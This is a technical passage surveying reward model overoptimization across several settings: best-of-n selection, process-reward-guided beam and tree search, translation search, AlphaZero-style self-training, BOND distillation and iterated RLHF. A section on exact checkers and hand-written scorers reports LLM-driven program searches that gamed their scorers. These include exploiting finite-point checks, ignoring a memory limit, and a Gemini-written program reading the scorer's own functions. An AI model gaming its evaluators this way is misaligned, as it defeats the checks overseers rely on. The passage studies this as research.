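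Using the high-scoring text that Kwa and colleagues found for the reward model Starling 7B in 1% of answers would raise the average score by only 0.019 (the paper gives 0.026, but multiplying its own figures gives 0.019). It would also require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the language model, because the model would almost never write that text. Kwa and colleagues mainly attribute the decline in the gold-model experiments to errors related to true value, but they leave open the possibility that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open models they examined.

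### Is best-of-n the best use of n answers?

A developer could use the same answers and scores in other ways, such as choosing at random among the high-scoring answers. Huang and colleagues asked how much true value best-of-n loses compared with the best possible method. Their analysis depends on two quantities.

One is the reward model's root-mean-square error, ε, on the original model's answers. The other is coverage, C, which measures how often the original model gives the answers that a better model would give. C is the ratio of the better model's probability for an answer to the original model's, averaged over the better model's answers, so a lower value means better coverage. If the original model is correct 10% of the time, and the better model gives only those correct answers in the same relative proportions, C is 10.

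With true values and scores between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the expected loss of best-of-n is at most

C/n + ε√n

The first term falls as n grows because a good answer is more likely to be among the candidates. The second rises because selection favours the reward model's mistakes. If C is 10 and ε is 0.01, both terms equal 0.1 at n = 100. With 10,000 answers, the second term reaches 1, the largest possible loss.

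Best-of-n selection can turn a small average error into a large one. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and one answer in 10,000 is worthless but gets a perfect score. Every other answer is scored correctly, and none of those is perfect. The root-mean-square error ε is then only 0.01, but best-of-n selects a worthless answer whenever the batch contains one. The chance of this is 1% with 100 answers and 63% with 10,000.

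With the best choice of n, the loss from best-of-n is proportional to (Cε²)^(1/3), while the best possible method achieves √(Cε²). In the example, these are 0.10 and 0.03. Huang and colleagues proved that on some problems best-of-n is limited to the slower rate even with the ideal n. A larger n helps the search find good answers but also exposes more errors in the reward model, so no single value is best for both. Huang and colleagues designed a more cautious selection rule that avoids this conflict.

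Best-of-n is nearly optimal under a stricter form of coverage, which requires both the average and the largest ratio between the two models' probabilities to be small. For example, suppose the better model gives one answer 0.1% of the time and the original model gives it once in a million, while the models otherwise agree. The average ratio is about 2, but the largest is 1,000. For questions with only right and wrong answers, the average and largest ratios are the same if the better model chooses among correct answers as described above. This may explain why the cautious rule often did no better than best-of-n in the experiments, which all used such questions.

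In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) argue that expected true value is the wrong measure when people only compare answers. They use the win rate, the probability that the selected answer is better than a random one from the original model, with ties counting as half. They also measure the reward model's error by the share of answer pairs it puts in the wrong order, rather than by squared error. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so doubling every score changes the squared error but not which answer is selected.

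The paper measures coverage by how much of the better model's probability exceeds M times the original model's. If the better model gives an answer 50% of the time and the original gives it 1% of the time, the excess is 30 percentage points at M = 20 and zero at M = 50. Under these assumptions, the worst-case loss of best-of-n with a well-chosen n is within a logarithmic factor of the lowest any method can achieve.

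The two results don't contradict each other, because a win rate ignores how much better the winning answer is. With a perfect evaluator, best-of-16 wins 94% of comparisons and best-of-100 wins 99%. An exceptional answer that the original model almost never writes can add at most one percentage point to that 99%, though it might add a great deal of true value. The win rate suits a chatbot whose users want a reliably better reply, while expected value is more relevant to someone searching for one outstanding design. For right-or-wrong questions, the two measures agree up to a constant factor, and so do the two papers' conclusions.

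Best-of-n can still fail when measured by win rate. Sriraman and Block proved an upper bound on the loss from reward model errors that grows with n times the share of misordered pairs, again with a logarithmic factor. If a reward model orders 72% of pairs correctly, like one described earlier, that product exceeds 1 with just four answers. The bound is then uninformative, because a loss in win rate can't exceed 1. The theory shows how the best achievable loss shrinks as reward models become very accurate, but it doesn't explain why best-of-n works well with today's less accurate ones.

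The guarantee also weakens when answers are compared with those of a different model, as in benchmarks that use a strong competitor as the baseline. The error term is then multiplied by the largest ratio of the competitor's probability for an answer to the original model's, which can be very large for long answers.

### Why the decline may not appear in practice

Best-of-n can return only answers that the language model writes. Each answer has n chances to appear, so selection can make it at most n times as likely as in a single sample. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from the model produced by the previous update, so small changes can accumulate.

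Because of this limit, further search takes much more computation. Doubling n doubles the computation needed to generate answers but adds at most 0.69 nats. Choosing the best of 100 answers gives 3.6 nats, and reaching the 10 nats of the largest OpenAI experiment would take 600 times as many answers. If the true value peaks at 1,400 answers, as in the first illustrative curve, a developer who never uses more than 100 will see only improvement.

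The limit can also exclude good answers. If the model solves a problem once in a million attempts, 100 attempts have a 0.01% chance of including a solution, and a better reward model can't raise that chance.

The n at which a reward model starts to fail may also depend on its training data. In both gold-model studies, the same language model produced the proxies' training answers and the answers they later ranked, so most candidates resembled the training data. A reward model trained on another model's answers could start to fail at a smaller n. Some declines begin early, such as the few that Gui and colleagues found in pools of 32 answers.

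A developer can look for the peak without running a separate experiment for every n. Gao et al. and Aouad et al. drew one large pool of answers per prompt and calculated the average result over all subsets of size n. In a pool of S answers, the one with the i-th lowest score has the highest score in a share C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(S, n) of the subsets, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. As n grows, the result depends on fewer and fewer top-scoring answers, so the developer most needs to check the true value of those answers. The calculation finds the best n only on average over the prompts tested, and an individual prompt can go wrong at a much smaller n, as in the riddle about the sponge.

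## What happens when a language model searches step by step under a learned verifier?

Best-of-n applies its reward model only after the language model has finished every answer. Step-by-step search scores answers while the model is still writing them, drops the weakest and continues the rest. Translation programs worked this way long before reasoning models did, and they showed that a weak search can hide an evaluator's faults.

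### The empty translation

A neural translation model gives every possible next word a probability, and a translation's score is the product of its words' probabilities. There are too many possible translations to score them all, so most programs use beam search, which extends several partial translations by one word at a time and keeps only the highest-scoring few. The number kept is the beam width.

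In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) built a slower search that always finds the highest-scoring translation. Each extra word multiplies the score by a number below 1, so the search can discard a partial translation as soon as its score falls below that of a complete one. They translated 2,169 English sentences into German and measured quality with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one on a scale from 0 to 100.

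| Search | BLEU | Missed the highest-scoring translation | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely word each time | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam width of 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the model gave its highest score to an empty translation. If each word of a 20-word translation has a probability of 0.7, the whole translation has a probability of about 0.0008, so an empty translation with a probability of 0.001 scores higher. Beam search usually drops the empty translation at the first word because many other openings are more likely.

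*P(Yes)* (2026), a paper on searching with a fixed model as judge, distinguishes search errors, where the search fails to find the highest-scoring option, from score errors, where the highest-scoring option is wrong. In translation, search errors had been hiding score errors, which reduced quality mainly through a bias toward short outputs. When Stahlberg and Byrne made exact search match the length of beam search's translations on a subset of the sentences, it equalled beam search's BLEU score of 37.0.

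### Scoring the steps of an answer

On reasoning problems, a language model usually searches over steps, such as lines or paragraphs of a solution. An outcome reward model scores a finished answer, whereas a process reward model (PRM) scores each step.

Developers train PRMs on two kinds of label. In one, people mark each step as correct or incorrect. In the other, a language model continues the solution many times from each step, and the label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. A PRM trained on the second kind is a value function, because it estimates how likely the model is to succeed from that step. The two labels can disagree, for example when a step only restates the problem, which is correct but brings the solution no closer.

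In step-level beam search, the language model might write 16 possible first steps. The PRM scores them, the program keeps the best four, and the model writes four continuations of each, which again makes 16 candidates. This repeats until the solutions are complete. Tree search can also return to a partial solution that it set aside.

Suppose each step has eight candidates, only one of which can still lead to the right answer. Its true value is two units above the others', and the verifier's score for each candidate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. A program that keeps only the highest-scoring candidate picks a dead end 29% of the time, so its chance of avoiding every dead end over five steps is 0.71⁵, or 18%.

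Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, proved a general result of this kind. If the chance of choosing a dead end at step t is at least δₜ, the chance of surviving T steps is at most

(1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂) … (1 − δ_T)

This holds even though their model assumes that scores become more accurate towards the end. A wider beam helps because the search then fails only if dead ends fill the whole beam. The result also assumes that a dead end is final, so it is too pessimistic for a language model that detects and corrects its own mistakes.

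Step-level search still has a large advantage when good steps are rare. Without any scoring, the model in the example would get all five steps right about once in 33,000 attempts. Step-level search generates about as much text as writing eight complete answers, and eight answers would include a correct one only 0.02% of the time. Whether step-level search beats best-of-n therefore depends on how often the language model produces good steps and how often the verifier rejects them.

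### Experiments with recent verifiers

In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of step score on five sets of questions. One was the product of the estimated probabilities that each step was correct, and the other was a prediction of eventual success. The language model had 1.5 billion parameters and each verifier had 7 billion. The beam search kept five partial solutions and generated five continuations of each. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

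| Method | MATH | Olympiad problems | Science | Common sense | Logic puzzles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, no verifier | 70.6 | 33.6 | 56.0 | 35.1 | 44.2 | 47.9 |
| Beam search on step correctness | 77.4 | 38.5 | 44.8 | 31.1 | 38.0 | 46.0 |
| Beam search on predicted success | 80.1 | 43.8 | 64.8 | 49.9 | 55.0 | 58.7 |
| 25 answers, votes weighted by step correctness | 80.5 | 43.6 | 67.0 | 49.8 | 56.2 | 59.4 |

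The verifiers were trained on problems from MATH. Beam search on step correctness helped on both sets of mathematics problems, but it did worse than taking a single answer on the other three sets. The scores were still useful on those three sets, since weighting votes between complete answers by score worked well.

Much of the loss came from choosing the final solution by its score. When Fadeeva and colleagues took a vote among the beam's five finished solutions instead of picking the highest-scoring one, average accuracy rose from 46.0% to 57.0%. The beam had often contained a correct solution, but a wrong one had scored higher. The search guided by step correctness also produced about 60% more text than the search guided by predicted success, which fits the explanation that it favoured correct steps that made no progress.

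Past a certain width, larger beams lowered accuracy outside the domain the verifiers were trained on. Accuracy began to fall at a beam width of about five on olympiad problems, and at three on science questions when step correctness guided the search. On MATH, beam search remained competitive. These tests used only 100 questions from each set, so the turning points are approximate.

Joo and Klabjan compared step-level beam search with best-of-n for two small language models on four sets of mathematics problems, using budgets of 16 and 64 solutions. Best-of-n was more accurate in nine of the 16 comparisons, beam search was more accurate in five, and two were ties. But beam search improved for both models on all four problem sets when the budget rose from 16 to 64. Neither method had begun to decline at these budgets, so the dispute in this setting is about whether step scores are worth using.

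*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared best-of-8 sampling, beam search and MCTS on 23 sets of mathematics problems. Best-of-8 averaged 72.7%, the best beam search 71.9% and MCTS 71.2%, and the differences were not statistically significant. At least one of the eight sampled answers was correct 79.8% of the time, so a better verifier could have raised the best-of-8 score by up to about seven points without tree search.

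Cinquin and colleagues also found that scores were less reliable early in a solution. The correlation between a step's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end but 0.37 ten steps earlier. Beam search must discard most of its early candidates using these less reliable scores, whereas best-of-n can use the final score. MCTS did comparatively well, perhaps because it used only the scores of finished solutions.

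The language models in these experiments had at most 7 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to much stronger ones. *FineVerify* (2026) used GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-flash on questions that require web research. It checks finished answers instead of steps, splitting each check into sub-questions and labelling each one supported, contradicted or not found. This method was more accurate than best-of-n or majority voting, at a modest extra cost. However, changing the scoring rule to give "not found" full marks instead of none lowered GPT-5-mini's accuracy on one benchmark from 60.5% to 50.5%.

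### Easy questions and hard ones

The best-known earlier experiment is in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024). It tested Google's PaLM 2-S* on 500 competition problems from MATH, with budgets of up to 256 solutions. Beam search did much better than best-of-n at small budgets but often did worse at large ones.

On the two easiest of five difficulty levels, beam search became less accurate as its budget grew, while best-of-n did not. On the next two levels, beam search consistently beat best-of-n, and on the hardest level no method made much progress. Some high-scoring solutions ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others were only one or two steps long. Snell and colleagues suggest that the verifier is mostly right on easy questions, so further search mainly amplifies its few errors, while on harder questions the language model needs help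 to find a correct solution at all.

Another method was meant to improve each step's score by having the model write up to three more steps before the PRM judged the result. With the same amount of compute, this method usually did worse than the others. The extra text left less compute for finding alternatives, so the worse results don't necessarily mean that looking ahead made the scores less accurate.

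Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, seem to find the opposite pattern, with search failing most on hard questions. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct. At each step, their beam search generated eight candidate continuations of every partial solution it kept. The table shows the coverage of beam search minus that of simple repeated sampling, in percentage points, for one of their language models on MATH. The outcome value model learned from final answers to predict whether a partial solution would succeed.

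| Verifier | Finished solutions | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome value model | 1 | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
| Outcome value model | 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |
| PRM | 1 | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 |
| PRM | 32 | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 |

Search helped at every level with a single solution but fell behind at every level with 32, even though it generated far more text. Yu and colleagues found that in 77% to 89% of the outcome value model's failures, the verifier had at some step discarded every candidate that could still succeed. The gap grew on problems harder than any in the training data, reaching 32.8 points for the outcome value model.

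The two studies are compatible because coverage and accuracy measure different things. If repeated sampling produces one correct solution among 32, the problem counts as solved under coverage, but the system still has to recognise that solution. Snell and colleagues measured the accuracy of the system's final answer. Beam search can improve that accuracy on hard questions while finding correct solutions to fewer problems overall.

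### How accurate does the verifier have to be?

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, derived a limit on the useful number of candidates. They assume that one candidate is correct and the others are wrong, with a gap of Δ between their true values and independent normal errors of standard deviation σ. The highest wrong score is expected to overtake the correct candidate's score at about

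n = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

This gives 2.6 candidates when Δ equals σ, 8.4 when Δ is twice σ and 91 when Δ is three times σ. A small improvement in the verifier therefore allows a much larger search.

Dalal and colleagues' model doesn't support their view that search may do worse than a single sample beyond this number. With four candidates and Δ equal to σ, the highest-scoring candidate is correct 55% of the time, compared with 25% for a random one. As with best-of-n, search does worse than a single sample only if the verifier makes another kind of error, such as scoring fluent but wrong steps above correct ones.

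The experiment compared two scores, perplexity and the output of a process reward model (PRM), on 5,975 questions using three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Perplexity measures how predictable the model finds its own text and is close to the score used in translation. Widening the beam from one to four raised accuracy by 3.4, 6.2 and 8.9 points with the PRM, and changed it by +0.1, −5.4 and −3.9 points with perplexity. The standard errors for perplexity were as high as 3.4 points at the widest beam, so the benefit of using the PRM is clearer than the harm from using perplexity.

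In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) controlled the verifier's accuracy. A language model wrote database queries and short programs for math problems, and the researchers scored the results using the known answers. To simulate an imperfect verifier, they inverted a set share of the scores at random. Tree search did worse than best-of-n when the verifier was 80% accurate or less, and overtook it only at about 90%. Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower.

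One reason for the high threshold is that their tree search gave each step the highest score among its simulated completions. If five completions of a step are all wrong, a verifier with 80% accuracy gives at least one of them a high score 67% of the time, and a verifier with 90% accuracy does so 41% of the time. A search that averaged the completions would probably tolerate more errors. Real verifiers also repeat their mistakes on similar steps, which random inversion doesn't reproduce, so the 90% threshold is specific to this design.

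### Tests that wrong answers can pass

Some systems don't rank answers at all. They keep generating until one passes a test, such as a set of unit tests, which run a program on examples and check its output. If each attempt has a probability p of being correct and f of being wrong but passing anyway, the accepted answer is correct with probability

p / (p + f)

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. More attempts make it more likely that an answer passes, but for a given problem they don't change how reliable the accepted answer is. In best-of-n, by contrast, a larger n can favour larger errors.

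In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this ceiling on two sets of programming tasks. They accepted programs that passed the original unit tests, then checked them with a much larger set. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. Even with unlimited attempts, some models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

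Across many problems, answers accepted on later attempts are also more likely to be wrong. Suppose that on an easy task, 50% of a model's attempts are correct and 1% are wrong but accepted, while on a hard task, 1% are correct and 2% are wrong but accepted. An accepted answer is then correct 98% of the time on the easy task and 33% on the hard one. The model usually passes the easy task within a few attempts, so almost all further attempts go to the hard one. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, these attempts are harmful on average. Stroebl and colleagues found that when such harm was counted, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even when computation was free.

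### Exact checkers and hand-written scorers

The ceiling disappears if f is zero, as it is with Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. An accepted proof therefore proves the statement as written. If a model proves a theorem in one attempt out of 1,000, it has a 63% chance of success within 1,000 attempts and more than 99.9% within 10,000. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended.

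A learned verifier can guide the search for such a proof without letting a false one pass the checker, but its errors can still make the search discard every route to a real proof. Coverage is the right measure here because the checker recognises any correct solution. Yu and colleagues found that guided search had much lower coverage than plain sampling at 32 solutions.

Many problems have no proof checker, but people can write a program that scores a solution. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses language models to rewrite programs repeatedly and keeps those that score well. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 67 mathematical problems, according to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026). AlphaEvolve matched most of the best known constructions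 and improved several.

The search also found loopholes in some problems that require a function to be positive everywhere, because the scorer checked only a finite set of points. As a simple illustration, −sin²(1000πx) is zero at every multiple of 1/1000 and negative everywhere else, so a scorer that tests only those multiples and rejects only negative values would accept it. Search finds such gaps between the score and the goal even when no part of the scorer is learned or noisy.

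Similar cases have turned up in other program searches:

- In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), programs had to choose which entries to keep in a limited memory. One kept everything, because the scorer never checked the limit.
- An AlphaEvolve user interviewed for *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) described a program that defined a new kind of list and changed what its length meant.
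- In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026), a program written by Gemini 3.5 Flash looked for the scorer's own functions while running and tried to use them to compare solutions.

In the last case, genuine solutions scored up to about 0.01 and the exploits usually scored above 0.015, so the researchers discarded everything above 0.015. That rule would also have discarded any genuine solution that scored that high.

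Evolutionary program search creates new programs by modifying high-scoring old ones, and *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and spread through later generations. Similarly, in a beam search, the continuations of one overrated step can fill the beam. But a hand-written scorer is easier to repair than a neural network, because a person can read it and add the missing check. *AgentDiscover* (2026) repaired several scorers from earlier studies this way.

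## Does training on search results correct the evaluator's errors or preserve them?

A program that searches usually chooses better moves than its networks would without search, so developers often use its choices as training data. The networks learn to reproduce those choices, which improves the next search, and the cycle repeats. Whether this also corrects the evaluator depends largely on what the evaluator is trained to predict. If it is trained on the actual results of games, the program will lose games from an overrated state it keeps reaching, and that state's score will fall. If the evaluator is trained on its own estimates, or never retrained at all, the error can persist.

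### How search results become training data

The general name for this cycle is expert iteration. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an exchange between an expert and an apprentice. The expert is a search that improves individual decisions, and the apprentice is a network that learns from those decisions and then guides the next search.

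AlphaZero's version has four steps, which Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, set out in detail:

1. The program plays a game against itself, running a search before every move.
2. Early in the game, it picks moves at random in proportion to their visits. Later, it plays the most-visited move. It also adds noise to the policy's probabilities so that the search tries more moves.
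3. When the game ends, the program stores every position with each move's share of the visits and the final result.
4. It trains the policy to predict the visit shares and the value output to predict the result, then starts new games.

For each position, training reduces

(z − v)² − Σ πₐ ln pₐ

where z is the result, v is the predicted result, πₐ is move a's share of the visits, and pₐ is the probability the policy gives it. The second part is smallest when the policy matches the visit shares.

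The visit shares come from a search that used the network's own value estimates, so when an overrated line attracts visits, training on those shares passes the error to the policy. The rules of the game determine the result, regardless of what the network predicted.

### Overrated and underrated options

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between actions A and B. It correctly estimates the value of A as 0.6. In each round, it takes the action with the higher estimate and moves that estimate halfway towards a training target. The table shows its estimate for B in three cases.

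| Round | B is worth 0.4, target is the real result | B is worth 0.8, target is the real result | B is worth 0.4, target is the current estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.525 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.525 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

When the agent overrates B and learns from results, it takes B twice and then switches to A. The estimate for B is still too high, but it no longer affects the choice. When the agent underrates B, it never takes B and loses 0.2 in every round. In the last column, the agent keeps taking the worse action because its target contains the same error.

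Exploration can show the agent that it has underrated an action. Trying B once would raise its estimate from 0.50 to 0.65, and the agent would prefer B from then on. But if the agent had a 10% chance of trying B in each round, there would still be a 35% chance that it hadn't tried B after ten rounds.

However, search can leave an overestimate uncorrected. If it rejects an overrated action before the agent takes it, the agent never gets the bad result that would correct the estimate. The same happened with the robot controllers whose planners chose every action.

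Hamrick, Bapst and colleagues (2019), in *Combining Q-Learning and Search with Amortized Value Estimates*, tested this on simulated block-stacking tasks. They trained a value function only on actions chosen by a ten-simulation search. Without search, the trained agent did very badly, which suggests that its value estimates were poor. On two of the three tasks, making the search much larger than in training could also hurt performance, because the search relied on those estimates at its leaves.

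One solution was to train the value function on the search's estimates for all the actions as well as on real experience. If the search found that an action was worse than expected, the value function learned this even if the agent never took it. The resulting agent outperformed the others on all three tasks. The search used an exact simulator, so its estimates contained reliable information about what each action would do.

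A policy can also learn something false from visit counts. In another experiment, each state offered 100 actions, and up to 95 of them ended the attempt. When 95 do, a search that tries ten actions at random has a 58% chance of missing all five safe ones. A policy trained on the visit counts from that search learns to prefer the bad actions the search happened to try. With larger searches, training on visit counts reliably solved the problem.

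### Real results reflect imperfect play

A game's result shows how well the players did from a position, which may differ from how well they could have done. In *Value targets in off-policy AlphaZero*, Willemsen, Baier and Kaisers demonstrate this with a corridor. At each step, the agent can move right or leave through one of two exits, worth 0 and −1. Reaching the far end earns 0.1, so the best policy is always to move right.

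If an agent must make eight correct moves in a row and takes each exit by accident 2.5% of the time, it reaches the end in 66% of attempts. Its average result is about −0.10, so leaving immediately for 0 looks better than starting down the corridor. This estimate is correct for an agent that explores, but too low for one that no longer makes random moves after training.

Willemsen and colleagues trained agents on a corridor of length eight with four value targets. Each agent played 40,000 games with 100 simulations per move and stored its values in a table instead of a neural network. The last column shows how often each agent visited a state near the far end.

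| Value target | What it contains | Visits |
|---|---|---|
| Game outcome, as in AlphaZero | The final result, including the effects of exploratory moves | 14 |
| Root search value | The average score over the whole search | 43 |
| Value of the most-visited move | The average score below that move | 106 |
| Greedy backup | The value at the end of the most-visited line | 540 |

Only the agent with the greedy backup learned to move right in every state. Its target excludes exploratory moves but usually contains the agent's own estimate instead of a real result. Willemsen and colleagues leave open whether this target suffers from the winner's curse. The corridor was unlikely to reveal the problem because no state was overrated at the start. Every estimate began at 0, and the true value under the best policy was 0.1.

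On Connect Four and a small version of the board game Breakthrough, all three alternatives to AlphaZero's target led to faster learning and stronger final play. The three differed little, so removing all exploration from the target mattered less than it did in the corridor.

The opponent's mistakes can mislead training too. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) used perfect solvers to check AlphaZero's play in Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns removing a square from a grid along with everything below and to the right of it, and whoever takes the top-left square loses. The researchers also trained a version whose policy learned from the solver's best moves, while its value output still learned from game results.

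| Game | Best moves played, AlphaZero | Best moves played, with solver labels | Lost positions later won, AlphaZero | Lost positions later won, with solver labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 84.9% | 14.4% | 17.4% |
| Chomp, 9×10 | 60.9% | 94.8% | 3.1% | 14.0% |
| Chomp, 10×11 | 47.4% | 100% | 4.3% | 0% |

The last two columns show how often a player won from a position that was lost against perfect play. Training on such a game would label a lost position as a win. AlphaZero played no perfect games in 60 attempts at each setting, and on both Chomp boards its first move turned a winning position into a losing one.

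On the 9×10 board, better play produced more misleading results. The version with solver labels made a mistake in 26 of its 60 games, on average after about 12 moves. One mistake at that stage can reverse the result for all six of the opponent's earlier positions, which would mislabel about 156 positions in total, and the researchers counted 149. When every position in a game gets the same result, a later first mistake can mislabel more positions.

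### Learning from estimates can still work

Training targets that contain estimates can still reflect real results. The rewards collected along the way are real, and a game eventually reaches a position where the rules determine the winner. In a game that lasts at most 42 moves, such as Connect Four, exact one-step updates to every position would carry the final results back to the starting position within 42 rounds.

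With the training targets that Efroni and colleagues recommend, a deeper search removes old errors faster. Their analysis also allows for training that adds a new error of up to ε to the values in every round and for a search of depth d that falls short of the best plan by up to δ. After many rounds, the policy's loss compared with the best possible policy is at most

(2γᵈε + δ) / ((1 − γ)(1 − γᵈ))

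With γ at 0.99 and a perfect search, this limit is 19,800ε for a one-step search, about 4,900ε for four steps and about 1,900ε for ten. These are worst cases, but they show that deeper search reduces the effect of new errors without removing it.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for learning from estimates. Its program trains without tree search. At each position it visits, the program uses its own value network to score the positions that every legal move would lead to, and takes the best score as the training target. During training, it makes a random move 30% of the time.

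Boige and colleagues compared the network's estimates with the true values in Connect Four and in Hex on a 7×7 board. The estimates were more accurate than those of an AlphaZero program trained on the same number of examples, even when AlphaZero used 512 simulations per move. Training was stable in all 20 runs on each game. When they put the new value network into AlphaZero's search and left the policy unchanged, the search made fewer errors at every size they tested.

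Overestimates may partly cancel in two-player games. In the earlier example with ten equally good actions, the highest estimate was 1.54 too high on average. Suppose a player choosing among ten moves overestimates their position by the same amount. One move earlier, the opponent is choosing among ten such positions, and each looks 1.54 too low on average from the opponent's side. Taking the maximum over ten new errors adds 1.54, which brings the average error back to zero. In a task with a single agent, the two errors would add up to 3.08 before discounting.

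The researchers didn't test this explanation, and the two programs differ in other ways that could matter. Exploratory moves lower the quality of AlphaZero's game results, but the researchers' program leaves such moves out of its targets. It also plays many random moves, so it encounters a wide range of positions. The researchers measured accuracy partly on positions from random play, which may have favoured their program, but this can't explain why the new value network also improved AlphaZero's search.

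When the program looked only one move ahead in Othello and 9×9 Go, it lost to an AlphaZero-style opponent. Putting the program's value network into the opponent's search still made the opponent stronger.

### Positions that the program never plays

A search scores many positions that never occur in a real game. AlphaZero starts every training game from the opening position and makes most of its random choices early, so its training data has little variety in later positions. Trudeau and Bowling addressed this by saving positions in an archive and starting many training games from them. One version saved positions the program had played, and another saved any position its search had examined.

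The table shows the average squared difference between the value estimates and the results of the program's own games, with a win counted as 1 and a loss as −1. "Played" means positions from games that began from the usual starting position, and "searched" means positions the search examined during those games.

| Training games start from | Connect Four, played | Connect Four, searched | 9×9 Go, played | 9×9 Go, searched |
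|---|---|---|---|---|
| The opening position | 0.196 | 0.161 | 0.293 | 0.244 |
| Played positions in the archive | 0.164 | 0.116 | 0.223 | 0.166 |
| Searched positions in the archive | 0.151 | 0.108 | 0.241 | 0.172 |

Starting from archived positions reduced the error in every column, even on the positions that standard AlphaZero trains on. By the end of training, the versions that started from archived positions won 59–64% of their Connect Four games and 64–67% of their Go games against AlphaZero.

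Wider coverage may not be the only reason. The archive versions started games partway through, which made them shorter, so these versions completed about twice as many games for the same amount of training and learned from more independent results. The errors also measure how far each program's predictions are from the results of its own play, not perfect play, so a program could predict its own games well and still misjudge who should win.

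Training on more search results doesn't help if the network can't learn the pattern in them. In Nim, players take turns removing objects from heaps, and whoever takes the last one wins. With the heap sizes written in binary, one above another, a position is lost for the player to move if every column contains an even number of ones. Heaps of 1, 2 and 3 are lost, but removing one object from the largest heap produces a won position. This kind of rule is hard for neural networks to learn because such a small change can reverse the answer.

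*Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) reports that an AlphaZero-style program struggled with Nim and that adjusting its training settings made little difference. The paper argues that even a little noise can break the cycle in which a better network leads to better search and better training data.

### Distilling best-of-n into a language model

Language models usually have no equivalent of a game's final result. In best-of-n, the only score comes from the reward model. Developers can train the language model to produce the highest-scoring answers directly, which is a form of distillation (training a network to reproduce what a search selects).

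*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) trains a language model to give each answer as often as best-of-n would select it, so that a single answer scores as high under the reward model as the best of n answers from the original model.

Developers can then repeat the process with the new model. If no two answers tie, an answer at percentile u among the original answers is at percentile uⁿ among the winners. A second round of best-of-n therefore has the same effect as choosing the best of n² original answers, and M rounds have the same effect as choosing the best of nᴹ.

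Repeated distillation removes the limit on computation that usually keeps best-of-n from over-optimizing the learned reward. The largest gold-model experiment needed 60,000 answers per prompt, but 16 rounds of best-of-2, each distilled perfectly, would have the same effect as choosing the best of 65,536 answers. On the two illustrative best-of-n curves given earlier, the true value would peak after three or four rounds with the worse reward model and after ten or eleven with the better one.

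BOND keeps the reward model fixed, so no new human judgements correct the model's errors. If the model ranks a bad answer too high, each round of training makes that answer more common. Sessa and colleagues warn that too large an n will eventually cause overoptimization. They also conjecture that BOND is harder to exploit than ordinary reinforcement learning because it uses only the ranking of answers and mainly discourages bad ones. Using ranks prevents a single huge score from dominating, but ordinary best-of-n also uses only ranks, and the true value of its answers still fell in the gold-model experiments.

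Google used the method to train several of its open Gemma models, and one of them beat a competing Mistral model on safety and instruction following. But the training curves show only that the reward model's score kept rising, not whether its errors mattered less or more by the end.

### Retraining the reward model

Heavy optimization against a fixed reward model can reduce the true value of a language model's answers. Iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (iterated RLHF) is meant to prevent this. After each round of training, people compare answers from the latest model, and developers train a new reward model on those comparisons.

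Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of this process in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for people, and the main proxies had 70 million. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts.

In the first round, the gold score eventually fell below zero as the language model moved further from its original version, but by the fourth round it stayed positive over the same range. The gap between the proxy and gold scores narrowed each round, though most methods improved little after the third, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

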